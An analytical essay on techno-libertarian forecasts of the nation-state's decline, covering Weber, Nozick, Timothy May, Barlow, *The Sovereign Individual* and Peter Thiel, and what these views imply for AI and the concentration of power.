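# Techno-libertarian views of the state's decline, and what they imply for AI and the concentration of power

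## The state and its techno-libertarian critics

Techno-libertarians hold that technology can and should increase individual freedom by reducing the reach of government. The view developed in the United States between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, mostly around Silicon Valley, among programmers, writers and investors who expected encryption and computer networks to put people and their money out of reach of tax authorities and censors. Its best-known book is *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), in which the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and the British journalist William Rees-Mogg forecast the end of the nation-state. Its best-known living advocate is probably the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in a 2009 essay about escaping politics through technology. These writers and their critics disagree partly because both sides use words loosely, starting with "the state".

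### What a state is, and what it can do

The usual definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he argued that the state can be defined only by its distinctive means, physical force, and not by its ends. A state is a group of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. Other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. A bouncer, for example, may throw a drunk out of a nightclub because the law allows it.

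Whether a government is a state does not depend on its size. A government could close its schools and pension offices and remain a state, but one that cannot stop militias from collecting tolls on its highways is ceasing to be one, even if it runs forty ministries.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in a 2004 talk on his book *State-Building*, drew the same contrast as a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis is scope, or how many things a government tries to do, from defence and policing to industrial policy. The vertical axis is strength, or how well it enforces its laws and carries out its decisions. Scope grew enormously over the twentieth century. By Fukuyama's figures, most developed states collected under 10 percent of GDP at its start, while by 2004 the average in continental Europe was about half. Strength did not change in step with scope. Russia after 1989 gave up central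 planning but also lost the ability to collect income tax or keep order on the streets of Moscow. New Zealand cut back what its government did in the 1980s and then got better at doing the rest. Both states became smaller, but few people would prefer Russia's result. Fukuyama reported that even the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who had once advised countries leaving socialism to privatise above all, had come to think the rule of law should come first.

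Political scientists call the vertical axis state capacity. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define it as the ability to perform core functions: defending the territory, keeping internal order, providing the basic infrastructure an economy needs and raising revenue. They break it into the abilities to extract taxes, coerce and administer. They also warn against judging capacity by results alone, because a state may choose not to use power it has. The warning applies to claims about technology. If a country collects no tax from cryptocurrency traders, its tax office may be unable to find them, or its parliament may have decided not to tax them, and only the inability is a sign of decline.

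Their estimates, which cover 1960 to 2015, show that the three abilities are closely linked. This gives some support to the view that a state that can no longer collect taxes will lose control of everything else. But in none of the countries and years compared had a technology removed one ability and left the others intact, so the estimates are weak evidence about what would happen if one did.

### The minimal state, and no state at all

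In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) gave the standard libertarian account of how much a state should do. He argued for a minimal, or "night-watchman", state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Anything larger, in his view, violates people's rights. In a passage of his preface quoted by the Foundation for Economic Education, he concludes that a state may not use coercion to make some citizens help others. That rules out most of what modern governments spend money on.

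Nozick also had anarchist opponents, who charged that every state, however small, violates rights. He took the charge seriously and thought political philosophy had to begin by asking whether there should be any state at all. He traced his interest in the subject to a long conversation with Murray Rothbard. Rothbard was the economist behind anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that private firms should take over everything the state does, including the work of police and armies. Nozick replied that competing protection agencies would grow into a minimal state without violating anyone's rights.

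A minimal state can still be a strong one. Nozick's state needs police, courts and the money to pay for them in order to stop theft and fraud, so it sits far to the left and high up on Fukuyama's chart. Rothbard's ideal can't be placed on the chart because it has no state.

In the draft article *No Mods, No Masters*, the law professors Sobel and Grimmelmann (2025) find the same split in the politics of the early internet. Libertarians wanted a government just large enough to protect individual rights, above all property. The article's main example of this view is a 1994 manifesto, "Cyberspace and the American Dream", by Esther Dyson, George Gilder, George Keyworth and Alvin Toffler, who quote Ayn Rand at length and give the state the job of defining and protecting property online. Anarchists rejected compulsory authority altogether. Some expected communities to govern themselves by patient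 deliberation, while others, closer to Rothbard, expected order to emerge by itself once individuals were free to deal with one another.

Despite this, the two currents mixed easily. Sobel and Grimmelmann attribute this to a shared dislike of centralised bureaucracy and to technological determinism, the belief that the right technology will bring about the right social order without anyone having to organise it. They call the blend cyberlibertarianism, a word they credit to the political theorist Langdon Winner. The split still matters when reading these texts, because a libertarian of the 1994 kind should be alarmed by a state too weak to enforce a contract, while an anarcho-capitalist would see an opportunity for a private firm.

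### Exit and voice

Sobel and Grimmelmann name exit as the most durable theme in this writing. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people can respond when a firm, organisation or country is getting worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change it by complaining, protesting or voting (voice). Exit from a government can mean emigrating, moving assets abroad, or trying to build a new community under different rules.

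The hope that exit will restrain rulers is much older than the internet. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Hirschman traced it to the eighteenth century, when a growing share of wealth took forms that its owners could move. Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed this as a restraint on arbitrary rule and taxation. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot made the same argument about people, writing that America's open door would "oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened". Hirschman remarked that Turgot treated a state that loses citizens like a firm that loses customers. He also pointed to several aboriginal societies in which people could easily leave and no state existed, which resembles what techno-libertarians hope for.

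But Hirschman thought exit could also do harm. Nineteenth-century emigration did little damage to the countries people left and may have helped Europe democratise. By the 1970s, however, capital flight was making needed reforms harder, and so many people were leaving Ireland and East Germany that their governments saw a threat to the state's existence. The effect depends on who can leave. In Montesquieu's day it was the wealthy, and a government that must please the people who can leave has less reason to please everyone else.

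### From crypto anarchy to the independence of cyberspace

Techno-libertarians added a new means of exit to this old argument. Timothy May, a Californian who called himself a techno-anarchist, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in mid-1988. He distributed it at a cryptography conference that year and read it aloud in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who promoted strong encryption. The manifesto is barely a page long, and May wrote in his *Cyphernomicon* that he had copied the style of the *Communist Manifesto* as a joke.

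May's reasoning is still serious. He predicted that encryption, combined with networks that pass each message through many relays, would let two people trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names. Reputation would replace legal identity as the basis for trust, since a trader with a long record of honest dealing has something to lose even under a pseudonym. A government that could not see who was dealing with whom could neither regulate nor tax the deal. May expected states to resist, citing national security, drug dealers and tax evaders, and he conceded that many of these worries "will be valid". He listed markets for assassination among the likely results, but he thought none of this would stop the technology from spreading.

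May's confidence rested on the premise that encryption defeats surveillance. In a 1992 exchange, kept in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, an interviewer suggested that a digital tax office might respond to every new disguise with a new way of watching. May replied, "Encryption always wins." Even if it does, that does not fully support his conclusion about taxes, because a government can tax a house, a payroll or a shop without reading anyone's messages. Encryption threatens the taxes that depend on seeing a transaction, and their share of a state's income depends on its economy.

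By 1995 this kind of thinking was common enough to attract a polemic, *The Californian Ideology*, by the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. *The Californian Ideology* described a "bizarre fusion" of San Francisco's hippie bohemia with the entrepreneurs of Silicon Valley. The heirs of the hippies looked forward to an electronic agora where everyone could speak freely, while the entrepreneurs looked forward to an electronic marketplace where everyone could get rich. Both groups were technological determinists, and this kept them from noticing that they wanted different things. In the marketplace version, as Barbrook and Cameron summarised it, information technology would radically reduce the power of the nation-state, and existing political and legal structures would "wither away".

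Their main evidence against this was historical. The American defence budget had subsidised successive generations of computers, and IBM built its first programmable digital computer after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. For its first twenty years the internet depended almost wholly on federal money. This history undermines the belief of some entrepreneurs that they had done it all themselves. It weakens the forecast less, because a state can fund the tools that later weaken it. The publisher of *The Internet Revolution*, a later reissue of the essay, says that the corporate take-over of the internet has vindicated it. The publisher has an interest in saying so, but the claim raises the possibility, which May's manifesto leaves out, that governments could lose power without individuals gaining it.

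*A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, the most famous text of the period, appeared a few weeks after the polemic circulated on the nettime mailing list. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sent it out from Davos on 8 February 1996. He was responding to the US Telecommunications Act, which by his account made swearing online punishable by a $250,000 fine. Barlow told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. The only law everyone there would recognise was the Golden Rule, he wrote, and governance would emerge from ethics and enlightened self-interest. Sobel and Grimmelmann discuss him with the libertarians because he stresses individual liberties, but the place he describes, with no elected government and no physical coercion, is close to anarchism.

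Near the end, Barlow declared people's "virtual selves" immune to sovereignty but conceded that "we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This leaves the state with nearly everything that makes it a state under Weber's definition, which rests on rule over bodies in a territory. A state institution also provided the relief from the act, when the US Supreme Court struck down the part Barlow objected to in 1997.

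### Four claims that travel together

Barlow also told governments, in a single sentence, that they had no moral right to rule cyberspace and no means of enforcement worth fearing. One half of that is ethics and the other half is a prediction, and either could be true without the other. Friends and critics of techno-libertarianism both make this slip, and they usually have some mixture of four claims in mind:

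- The state will decline. This is a forecast. Its evidence is the record of what governments can tax, enforce and control over time, with care to separate lost ability from a change of policy.
- The state should decline. No trend in tax receipts can settle this. It depends on what rights people have, as Nozick argued, and on what they would lose along with the state's services.
- Powerful technologists want it to decline. The people meant are the founders, executives and investors who control large technology companies, and the evidence is what they say in public, what they pay for and which government contracts they sign.
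- Its decline would spread power. This is a claim about cause and effect, and the places to test it are those where states have weakened and somebody else has picked up what they dropped.

A person can hold one of these views without holding the others. A civil servant may expect the state to decline and dread it. An investor may want lower taxes and a larger defence budget, and so want a state that does less but is stronger. May was sure that the state would lose control and welcomed it, yet the consequences he listed included extortion, which does not put power in the hands of free individuals. Critics also conflate these views when they quote a billionaire's dislike of government as proof that government is in danger.

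Power becomes concentrated when a small group gains the ability to make decisions for a society without effective checks, such as courts, elections, strong rivals or the freedom of others to leave. The group may be a junta, a ruling party, a company's board or one person with a majority of the voting shares. The definition has to include both governments and companies, because if it covered only governments, any weakening of the state would count as spreading power, and if it covered only companies, every new regulation would count as a gain for liberty.

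Artificial intelligence has made this old dispute urgent. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people could stall or refuse. AI systems that do the work of clerks, analysts and perhaps soldiers could remove that need for whoever controls them, whether a government or one of the few private companies that train the most capable models. But if the same systems ran on millions of people's own machines, they could give individuals the independence from the state that May expected from encryption.

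## The Sovereign Individual and the forecast of the nation-state's end

Rees-Mogg had edited *The Times* of London before he and Davidson began writing together. In their first two books, *Blood in the Streets* (1987) and *The Great Reckoning* (1991), they used long stretches of history to predict what markets and governments would do next. Their third, *The Sovereign Individual* (February 1997), is more ambitious than anything by May or Barlow. In it, they tried to explain why large states exist at all, and concluded that the reason was disappearing.

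### Megapolitics and the returns to violence

*The Sovereign Individual* starts from the premise that people resort to violence because they often gain from it. A mugger who takes a wallet and an army that seizes an oil field both use force for gain, and how much they get depends on conditions that neither controls. The book calls the study of those conditions megapolitics. Its term "returns to violence" means what an organisation gains from using or threatening force, relative to what the force costs.

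The size of governments depends on how these returns change with scale. If an army of 10,000 can take and hold more than ten times as much as an army of 1,000, small lords will lose to big ones and territories will merge. If a small group can hold off a large one, as often happened in the Middle Ages, power fragments. *The Sovereign Individual* usually shortens this to "rising" or "falling" returns to violence, which is confusing because the book also predicts that gangs will do better when large armies do worse.

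They sort the conditions into four groups, "somewhat arbitrarily" by their own admission:

- **Topography.** No government has ever monopolised force on the open sea. In Egypt and Mesopotamia, whoever controlled the irrigation water could starve dissenters, so governments there were rich and despotic. Most Greek farmers lived near the coast and could export wine and olive oil, which paid for armour and made them hard to ignore.
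- **Climate.** The authors blame the cold of the seventeenth century for the crop failures behind a wave of rebellions in the 1640s.
- **Microbes.** Measles cleared the way for Europeans in the Americas, while malaria kept their armies out of much of tropical Africa until they had quinine.
- **Technology.** This changes fastest, and the authors expect it to matter most. They ask whether a weapon favours attack or defence, whether amateurs can afford it, how large a group it takes to use it and how many people have it. They also consider the size of businesses, since large firms do best in a large trading area and so help to pay for a large government.

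A technology can concentrate power at first and disperse it later, depending on who has it. The best example in *The Sovereign Individual* is the machine gun. In the late nineteenth century only the European powers had it, and they used it to expand their empires. After the Second World War it was widely available and helped bring those empires down.

*The Sovereign Individual* gives what people want almost no role in its theory, noting that no crowd ever marched to demand greater economies of scale. It treats political ideals as products of military need. In its account, chivalry kept knights loyal to their lords, citizenship got conscripts to fight in the trenches, and each ideal loses its influence once armies no longer depend on it.

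### How gunpowder built the nation-state

*The Sovereign Individual* dates the modern age from about February 1495, when the French king Charles VIII used new bronze cannon to knock down the walls of San Giovanni in Italy. A medieval knight could outfight dozens of peasants, and a lord with enough knights could defy his king. A commoner could quickly learn to fire a gun, but equipping an army with them cost so much that only a ruler with rich subjects could afford it. Kings who got on well with merchants bought more cannon than their rivals and defeated them.

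*The Sovereign Individual* draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who held that in war a state's total output counted for more than its efficiency. The book compares this to sumo, where a lean wrestler who is strong for his weight still loses to a giant. Poland shows what could happen to a state that failed to build a large army. In 1760 its king had 18,000 soldiers, while Austria, Prussia and Russia had at least 100,000 each. Poland's nobles had 30,000 men of their own, so the king had to ask them for money, and they could refuse. By 1795 the three neighbours had divided up the whole country. Rulers elsewhere learned to bypass the nobles and tax millions of ordinary people directly, each of whom paid too little to make organised resistance worth the effort.

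*The Sovereign Individual* explains democracy in the same way, arguing that the welfare state outlasted its rivals because it could raise more money for war. The Soviet Union owned everything, which left people little reason to produce. Western governments let people get rich and then taxed much of the wealth away, with the support of voters who received a share.

But most of the money did not go to war. *The Sovereign Individual* itself reports that the armed forces, police, courts and prisons together took only about 10 percent of American government revenue. Davidson and Rees-Mogg would answer that benefits won the votes that kept taxes high. Even so, military need explains only part of what these governments do, so there is less reason to expect the rest to disappear when large armies lose their value.

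### The Church around 1500

The same period broke the power of the medieval Church, and *The Sovereign Individual* argues that the nation-state of the 1990s was in a position like the Church's around 1500. The book describes both as overgrown monopolies that took in record revenues and still could not cover their costs. The Church held more than half the land in some countries, such as Bohemia. It regulated marriages, wills and trade, and it sold exemptions from its own rules. Cloth makers needed alum for dyeing, and when they started buying cheap Turkish alum instead of alum from papal mines at Tolfa, the Vatican declared the Turkish product sinful.

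Then the printing press let a shop produce in hours what had taken monks months to copy. The Church tried to suppress printing, so printers set up where its authority was weakest. The Sovereign Individual predicted that American restrictions on encryption would fail in a similar way. Protestants also offered a cheaper religion. They scrapped forty feast days, which the book estimates freed at least 300 working hours a year for everyone who stopped observing them. They also taught that faith could save a soul without expensive masses for the dead. This appealed to merchants who had just discovered how much they could earn by investing in a spice voyage.

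The comparison between the nation-state and the medieval Church is good evidence that a dominant institution can lose its hold within decades while the people in charge fail to see it coming, but poor evidence that individuals will inherit the power. As *The Sovereign Individual* notes, governments took over the regulating that the Church had done, and gunpowder was making those governments larger. Taken literally, the parallel suggests that an even bigger organisation will replace the nation-state. The book instead expects very small governments, or something close to anarchy, on the grounds that computers favour small units where cannon favoured large ones. That claim needs separate evidence, because the comparison with the Church doesn't support it. The book also points to a 500-year cycle of turning points in Western history, but concedes that the cycle has repeated too few times to be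 statistically significant.

### Government as a protection business

*The Sovereign Individual* takes its economics largely from Frederic Lane, a historian of medieval Venice. It cites his 1958 essay "Economic Consequences of Organized Violence" and uses it as a point of departure. Lane treated a government as a business that sells protection, and asked who controls the business.

A government's owner, such as a medieval lord or the Sultan of Brunei, keeps costs low and taxes high and keeps the difference. Employees who control a government want more jobs and better pay, so costs rise and the government tends to run deficits. Customers want protection to be cheap. Lane's example of customer control was Venice, where a group of wholesale merchants ran the government for centuries and paid for its services. The Sovereign Individual adds the early United States, where, by the book's estimate,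 only the tenth of the population that paid for the government could vote.

Lane assumed that democracy puts governments under their customers' control. *The Sovereign Individual* bases much of its case against the welfare state on rejecting this assumption. It argues that the people who pay most of the tax do not decide how to spend it, while public employees vote, as do millions of people on benefits, whom the book counts as employees who don't have to turn up for work. It compares income tax to a telephone company charging $50,000 for a call because the caller closed a $125,000 deal on the line.

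The comparison works only if taxpayers buy little besides protection. Taxes also pay for the public schools where an employer's workers learned to read, and for the pensions of people who paid in for forty years. The Kirkus review similarly complained that *The Sovereign Individual* treats the state as a war machine with an appetite for revenue and overlooks functions that other people may value. The book's examples of customer control also count against the hope that it will spread power, because in Venice and the early United States a fairly small minority governed everyone else.

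### What the microprocessor changes

If large-scale force built the nation-state, anything that makes such force less useful should help dismantle it. *The Sovereign Individual* predicts that computers will do this in two ways, which it tends not to distinguish.

One reason *The Sovereign Individual* gives for the state's decline is that computers let small groups do damage that once took an army. The book predicts "cybersoldiers" who work for tiny organisations or for themselves. It also argues that defence is gaining on attack, which makes distant territory more expensive to control. Large states would then lose their main advantage, and a small, well-run government could survive next to a large, wasteful one. In this sense, the book says, efficiency will come to matter more than power.

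The other has to do with wealth. A field or a factory stays where it is, and the state can seize it. But more and more wealth comes from ideas, and anyone with a portable computer and a satellite link can run an information business from almost anywhere. The Sovereign Individual says that the state is used to treating taxpayers as a farmer treats his cows, but that "Soon, the cows will have wings". Like May, it expects encryption to hide these businesses' dealings from tax collectors.

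These two claims need different evidence, because a state with an unbeatable army can still lose track of money. On fighting, *The Sovereign Individual* emphasizes the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, which it reads as a sign that returns to violence were falling, just as the fall of San Giovanni had been a sign that they were rising. This argument is circular, because the returns to violence are supposed to explain why states rise and fall, so they need to be measured in some way other than by watching states rise and fall.

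The claim about wealth is stronger, since it does not depend on who would win a war. Its weakness is that even if encryption hides a fortune, the police can still arrest the person who knows the password. Barlow more or less conceded this when he left governments their rule over bodies. *The Sovereign Individual* recognizes the problem too. It predicts that desperate governments will hold rich people to ransom "in an almost medieval fashion", which makes sense only if force against people is still profitable. The obvious way for the rich to avoid this is to live somewhere else, so the claim depends heavily on how easily they can leave.

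### How much a government can charge someone who can leave

The authors predict that governments will have to treat people as customers because of jurisdictional competition, the rivalry between governments for mobile people and capital. A small model shows how this works. Let S be what a government's services are worth to a person each year. Let C be the yearly cost of leaving, which includes lost business, distance from family and the expense of moving, spread over time. The most the government can charge before the person goes is:

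T = S + C

An investor might value her government's services at $50,000 a year. If leaving would cost her $400,000 a year, mostly because her work depends on being near her clients, the government can charge her up to $450,000. If she starts dealing with clients online and the cost of leaving drops to $100,000, the most the government can charge falls to $150,000, even though its services are just as good. If leaving became free, the government could charge her no more than the $50,000 its services are worth to her, which is the outcome *The Sovereign Individual* predicts.

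A low-tax rival further limits how much the government can tax the investor. Suppose another country offers the same $50,000 of services for $20,000, a net gain to her of $30,000 a year before the cost of leaving. Her own government can now charge at most $120,000. If leaving became free, it could charge no more than the rival's $20,000.

The model assumes that the investor's income moves with her and that moving ends her tax bill. But a landlord's rents stay where the buildings are, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The model also assumes that governments compete instead of agreeing on a minimum rate, and that they do nothing to make leaving more expensive. The Sovereign Individual anticipated that governments would try, and attacked President Clinton's 1995 proposal for an exit tax on wealthy Americans as a "Berlin Wall for Capital". In the model, such a tax raises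 C and therefore the amount a government can charge.

A lower ceiling also does not necessarily mean a lower tax bill. If the investor was already paying $140,000, the government loses no revenue when the ceiling falls from $450,000 to $150,000.

Most people are also less mobile than she is. *The Sovereign Individual* reports that the top 1 percent of American taxpayers paid 28.7 percent of all income tax. If they all cut their bills by two-thirds, income tax receipts would fall by about 19 percent. If they all left and paid nothing, receipts would fall by the full 28.7 percent. Receipts would fall by half or more only if a large part of the middle class escaped too. The book predicts that the number of escapees will eventually reach the millions, but employees on a payroll are much easier to tax than investors who work from a laptop.

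### What forty years of tax adds up to

To show wealthy readers what staying in their country costs them, *The Sovereign Individual* calculates what a yearly tax bill would have grown to if invested. It assumes $5,000 a year of "excess" tax, meaning tax beyond the value of what the taxpayer gets back, over forty years. By the book's calculation, this lowers a person's net worth by $2.2 million at a 10 percent return and by $44 million at 20 percent.

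The standard formula multiplies the yearly sum by ((1 + r)^40 − 1) / r, where r is the annual return. This gives the value if the investor puts in the money at the end of each year. If she puts it in at the start, every payment earns one more year's return.

| Annual return | $5,000 at the end of each year | $5,000 at the start of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $604,000 | $634,000 |
| 10 percent | $2.21 million | $2.43 million |
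| 20 percent | $36.7 million | $44.1 million |

The book's $2.2 million figure matches the middle column and its $44 million figure matches the last, so the authors seem to have switched methods between the two. This small slip matters far less than the choice of return. Very few investors have earned 20 percent a year for forty years. At 5 percent, $200,000 of payments grows to about $604,000, less than a seventieth of the book's larger figure.

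Inflation shrinks the totals further. *The Sovereign Individual* reports that the dollar lost 84 percent of its value between 1949 and the middle of 1995. At that pace, $2.2 million in forty years would buy about what $460,000 buys today. Avoiding $5,000 a year in wasted tax would still be worth something, but many people would not leave the country for it.

### The forecasts

The opening chapter contains most of the predictions that later readers remember:

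- **Taxes.** Governments' taxing capacity will fall by 50 to 70 percent. The authors attach no date to this figure.
- **The online economy.** By 2025 it will have "many millions of participants", some of them worth more than $10 billion each, and an income below $200,000 a year may count as poor there. It will have no taxes, no welfare and no government. The authors expect it to become the world's largest economy by the second decade of the century.
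- **Money.** Private digital currencies will replace government money, and governments will largely lose the ability to raise revenue through inflation.
- **The state.** The nation-state "will not survive in anything like its present form". Small territories will do better than large ones, and authority will overlap as it did in the Middle Ages. Leagues of merchants will protect their members and help to enforce contracts.
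- **Democracy.** Representative democracy will fade away, and people will choose among providers in an online market instead.

Rhodes (2021), in *The march of the sovereign individuals*, cites another forecast for 2025: it would be evident by then "that you cannot make a superstate work", and China, the United States and the European Union would be close to collapse or turned into voluntary associations. Four years before that deadline, Rhodes already called governments "remarkably resilient".

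Losing tax revenue is different from losing the monopoly on force. A government that can collect only half as much tax has less capacity but may still be a state in Weber's sense, whereas it would no longer be one if overlapping authorities had their own soldiers. *The Sovereign Individual* treats the first loss as though it led directly to the second. It might, if a government could no longer pay its police. But the book itself says that police, courts and soldiers take a small share of the budget, so a government could lose much of its revenue and still afford them.

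*The Sovereign Individual* also expects readers to doubt its forecast. It argues that people inside a dying system seldom notice, and that their leaders have every reason to deny it. After a Germanic commander deposed the last Western Roman emperor in 476, it notes, the Senate went on meeting, officials kept their titles, and a generation passed before anyone wrote that the empire had fallen. The argument may be true, but it makes the general forecast hard to refute, since a believer can dismiss any working parliament as a façade. The predictions with numbers and dates are more useful because they can be proven wrong.

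### Who would pay for it

*The Sovereign Individual* acknowledges that not everyone would gain. It expects small-scale violence to become more profitable as large-scale violence becomes less so, causing crime to rise and gangs to grow. It says that the Russian mafia, drug lords and renegade intelligence agencies already behave like small states and will increasingly hold power behind the scenes. New organisations may resemble the Knights Templar, a medieval religious order with money and soldiers but no fixed territory.

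*The Sovereign Individual* predicts that incomes will become more unequal within countries and more equal between them. It puts the average income of the richest 15 percent of the world's people at $21,000 a year and that of everyone else at $1,000, and it expects this "hoarded advantage" to shrink as able people in poor countries find work online. It predicts that people of "middle talent" in rich countries will resent the change most. It also predicts that governments will no longer be able to redistribute much income to them, and that only the poor will still suffer from inflation, because everyone else will have moved into private money.

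*The Sovereign Individual* predicts that the losers will fight back. Some will attack the new technology, and nationalism will appeal to people with few skills as the welfare state collapses. The book also expects governments to censor information, seize property and sabotage useful inventions. It allows that they could succeed in suppressing the technology, in which case "a new form of serfdom may yet emerge". The book considers this unlikely, but the possibility does not fit well with its claim that microprocessors will "inevitably" destroy the nation-state.

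*The Sovereign Individual*'s treatment of Peru is more troubling. In 1992 (the book says 1993), President Alberto Fujimori shut down the country's congress. The book suggests that historians may call this the "first postmodern coup", and defends it. It argues that Peru's legislators were corrupt and blocked reform, and it cites Fujimori's approval rating of more than 70 percent and the economy's growth of 12.9 percent in 1994. In Lane's terms, the book presents a congress run for the government's employees and a president willing to fire them. But a president who can close the legislature has fewer checks on his power, even if he sells state companies, so the book was welcoming more concentrated power along with a smaller government.

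They briefly mention automation in the same opening chapter. They write that early "digital servants" already obey whoever controls the computers that contain them, as a genie obeys the owner of the lamp. Rhodes quotes a similar phrase of theirs, "tools with a voice", for machines that would assist in work and war. In 1997 the person who controlled a computer was often the person sitting at it, so the image suited a book about independent individuals. If a company or a government owned the computers, the servants would obey it instead.

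### Forecast, programme or investment advice

The first edition had the subtitle *How to Survive and Thrive During the Collapse of the Welfare State*, and the book addresses the reader throughout as "you", someone with assets to protect. Laissez Faire Books, a libertarian bookseller, listed it on its investment page, and in December 1997 a subscriber to the Cypherpunks list passed on the catalogue entry in *Not quite as much Blood in the Streets* (frissell, 1997).

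The Sovereign Individual promotes its authors' forecasting record, as many investment writers do with their own. It says they predicted the collapse of communism, the civil war in Yugoslavia and, before October 1987, a stock market crash. It also lists some misses, including a worldwide credit collapse that had not happened and a spread of Soviet nuclear weapons that had been smaller than they feared. This is more candid than most such lists, but nobody can work out a success rate from it because the authors chose the entries themselves.

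In an early review, Kirkus Reviews called the book's argument original and praised its serious thought about technology, but described its ideal as an "investor's utopia". It also objected to wild claims, such as a reference to the "poorly disguised murder" of the Clinton aide Vincent Foster. Kaza (1998) opened *The Sovereign Individual*, a review for the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education, by remarking that the plot sounded like science fiction. Rhodes recalls that the book attracted little attention at first and later became a cult text, most recently among Bitcoin entrepreneurs. It was famous in Silicon Valley by the time Thiel wrote a preface for the 2020 edition, though Weyl (2022), in *Sovereign Nonsense*, still found that few people in ordinary intellectual circles had read it.

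The book's advice can be useful even if its forecast is wrong. An investor who sees a one-in-ten chance of ruinous taxes on the rich may sensibly open a foreign account or apply for a second passport without believing that the nation-state is dying. Her precautions are therefore not evidence for the forecast.

It is harder to settle whether the book is also a political programme. Strictly speaking it can't be one, because its authors hold that technology decides the outcome and that what people want has little effect. Yet if enough wealthy readers took the advice and moved their money, tax revenues would fall and the forecast would start to look more accurate. Open Forum's *The rise of the ‘sovereign individual’*, an essay by the literary scholar Alexander Howard, goes further, arguing that the book gives technology billionaires an "intellectual alibi" for building the future it describes.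 Howard's evidence is mostly their purchases of remote land and their praise for the book, which the investor Marc Andreessen called the most thought-provoking he had read about the twenty-first century. This evidence would fit a wish to bring down the state, but the billionaires may only want somewhere safe to be if it falls.

Rhodes looked for the book's influence in British politics and found an odd case. Rees-Mogg's son Jacob belonged to a group of Conservative members of parliament who wanted Britain to leave the European Union, with or without a deal. Some of its supporters hoped to turn London into a lightly regulated "Singapore-on-Thames", an idea that could have come straight from his father's book. But the campaign to leave won its votes by appealing to the nation-state, whose end the book had forecast.

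## Peter Thiel on escaping politics, 2009 to 2020

Thiel read *The Sovereign Individual* in the summer of 1998, when he was starting the online payments company PayPal. He said in a 2019 conference talk (Mind Matters, *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*) that the book had inspired him to build PayPal as a "libertarian project" that would free people's money from central banks. He later made the first outside investment in Facebook and co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Few of the book's readers have had so much money to put into its ideas. But in his own writing on politics, Thiel does not assume, as the book does, that technology will win by itself.

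### Giving up on voters

Thiel argued for escaping politics in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. He was replying to Patri Friedman of the Seasteading Institute, who had argued that libertarians should put less effort into persuasion and instead build working examples of free societies, such as settlements at sea.

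Thiel agreed, and explained why by recounting his own disappointments. As a Stanford student in the late 1980s he started a newspaper to challenge campus orthodoxies. It won some victories, including the end of the university's speech codes, but he compared most of the effort to trench warfare that never moved the centre of the debate. As a young lawyer and trader in Manhattan in the 1990s he came to think that capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd". He blamed the financial crisis that followed in the next decade on debt that the government had encouraged by insuring people against their own bad bets, and he watched the government respond with more debt and more government. By 2009 he considered educating the public "a fool's errand".

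Thiel traced the trouble to 1920. He wrote that the depression of 1920–21 was the last in the United States that did not bring massive government intervention, and that a decade of strong growth followed it. Since 1920, he argued, an enormous increase in the number of people on welfare and the extension of the vote to women had turned "capitalist democracy" into an oxymoron. He called these two groups "notoriously tough for libertarians." He summed up the lesson in his best-known sentence, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

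The remark about women drew the angriest response. In a later note, which Cato Unbound copied below the essay, Thiel said he had only repeated a common observation about how men and women vote. He called it absurd to suggest that women would lose the vote or that this would solve anything, and wrote that he didn't think "any class of people should be disenfranchised". The note rules out reading the essay as a proposal to restrict the vote. But Thiel did not withdraw his main claim, that elections were not worth relying on regardless of who votes, and wrote that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

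### Three frontiers and a race

If voters will not choose a free society and every piece of land already has a government, a libertarian has to find somewhere new. Thiel named three possibilities.

The nearest escape was cyberspace. Thiel wrote that PayPal's founding vision was "a new world currency, free from all government control and dilution", which would mean "the end of monetary sovereignty". Monetary sovereignty is a government's power to issue the money its people use and to decide how much exists. This power lets a government pay its debts by printing money, which dilutes everyone's savings. The government would lose that option if people kept their savings in a currency it did not issue. Thiel also hoped that companies like Facebook would make room for communities that ignored national borders, though he conceded that an escape into a virtual world "may be more imaginary than real".

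Outer space offered unlimited room, but rockets had improved only modestly since the 1960s, and Thiel did not expect libertarian colonies there before the second half of the century. He thought floating settlements at sea were riskier than the internet but much more realistic than space travel, and he was helping to pay for Friedman's attempt to build them.

May had been certain that encryption would beat the state, and Davidson and Rees-Mogg called the nation-state's destruction inevitable. Thiel warned libertarians against this kind of confidence. He thought politics and technology were in "a deadly race", perhaps a very close one, and that the result may depend on "a single person who builds or propagates the machinery of freedom". He believed the state should shrink but did not predict that it would. This position is easier to defend than Davidson and Rees-Mogg's forecast, and it gives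 an investor a reason to act. It also makes everyone else's freedom depend on what a few inventors and their backers decide to build.

PayPal became a successful business, but Thiel told the COSM audience that the monetary part of the vision had turned out to be "quite hard to do". Electronic money was supposed to weaken central control, but in practice it often strengthened it, especially after the September 11 attacks and the Patriot Act, when American regulators learned to follow payments more precisely. His main example was e-gold, a system of anonymous, encrypted certificates backed by gold. Its servers were scattered around the world, but the company had an office in Florida. Criminals used the system, prosecutors went after the people who ran it, and it closed. Thiel thought Bitcoin's inventor had learned from this and so stayed anonymous. If the government knew the inventor's identity,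 he said, it would "probably do some very unpleasant things to that person".

E-gold is useful evidence on May's slogan that encryption always wins. Shutting it down didn't require breaking the encryption, because the police could find the business's owners.

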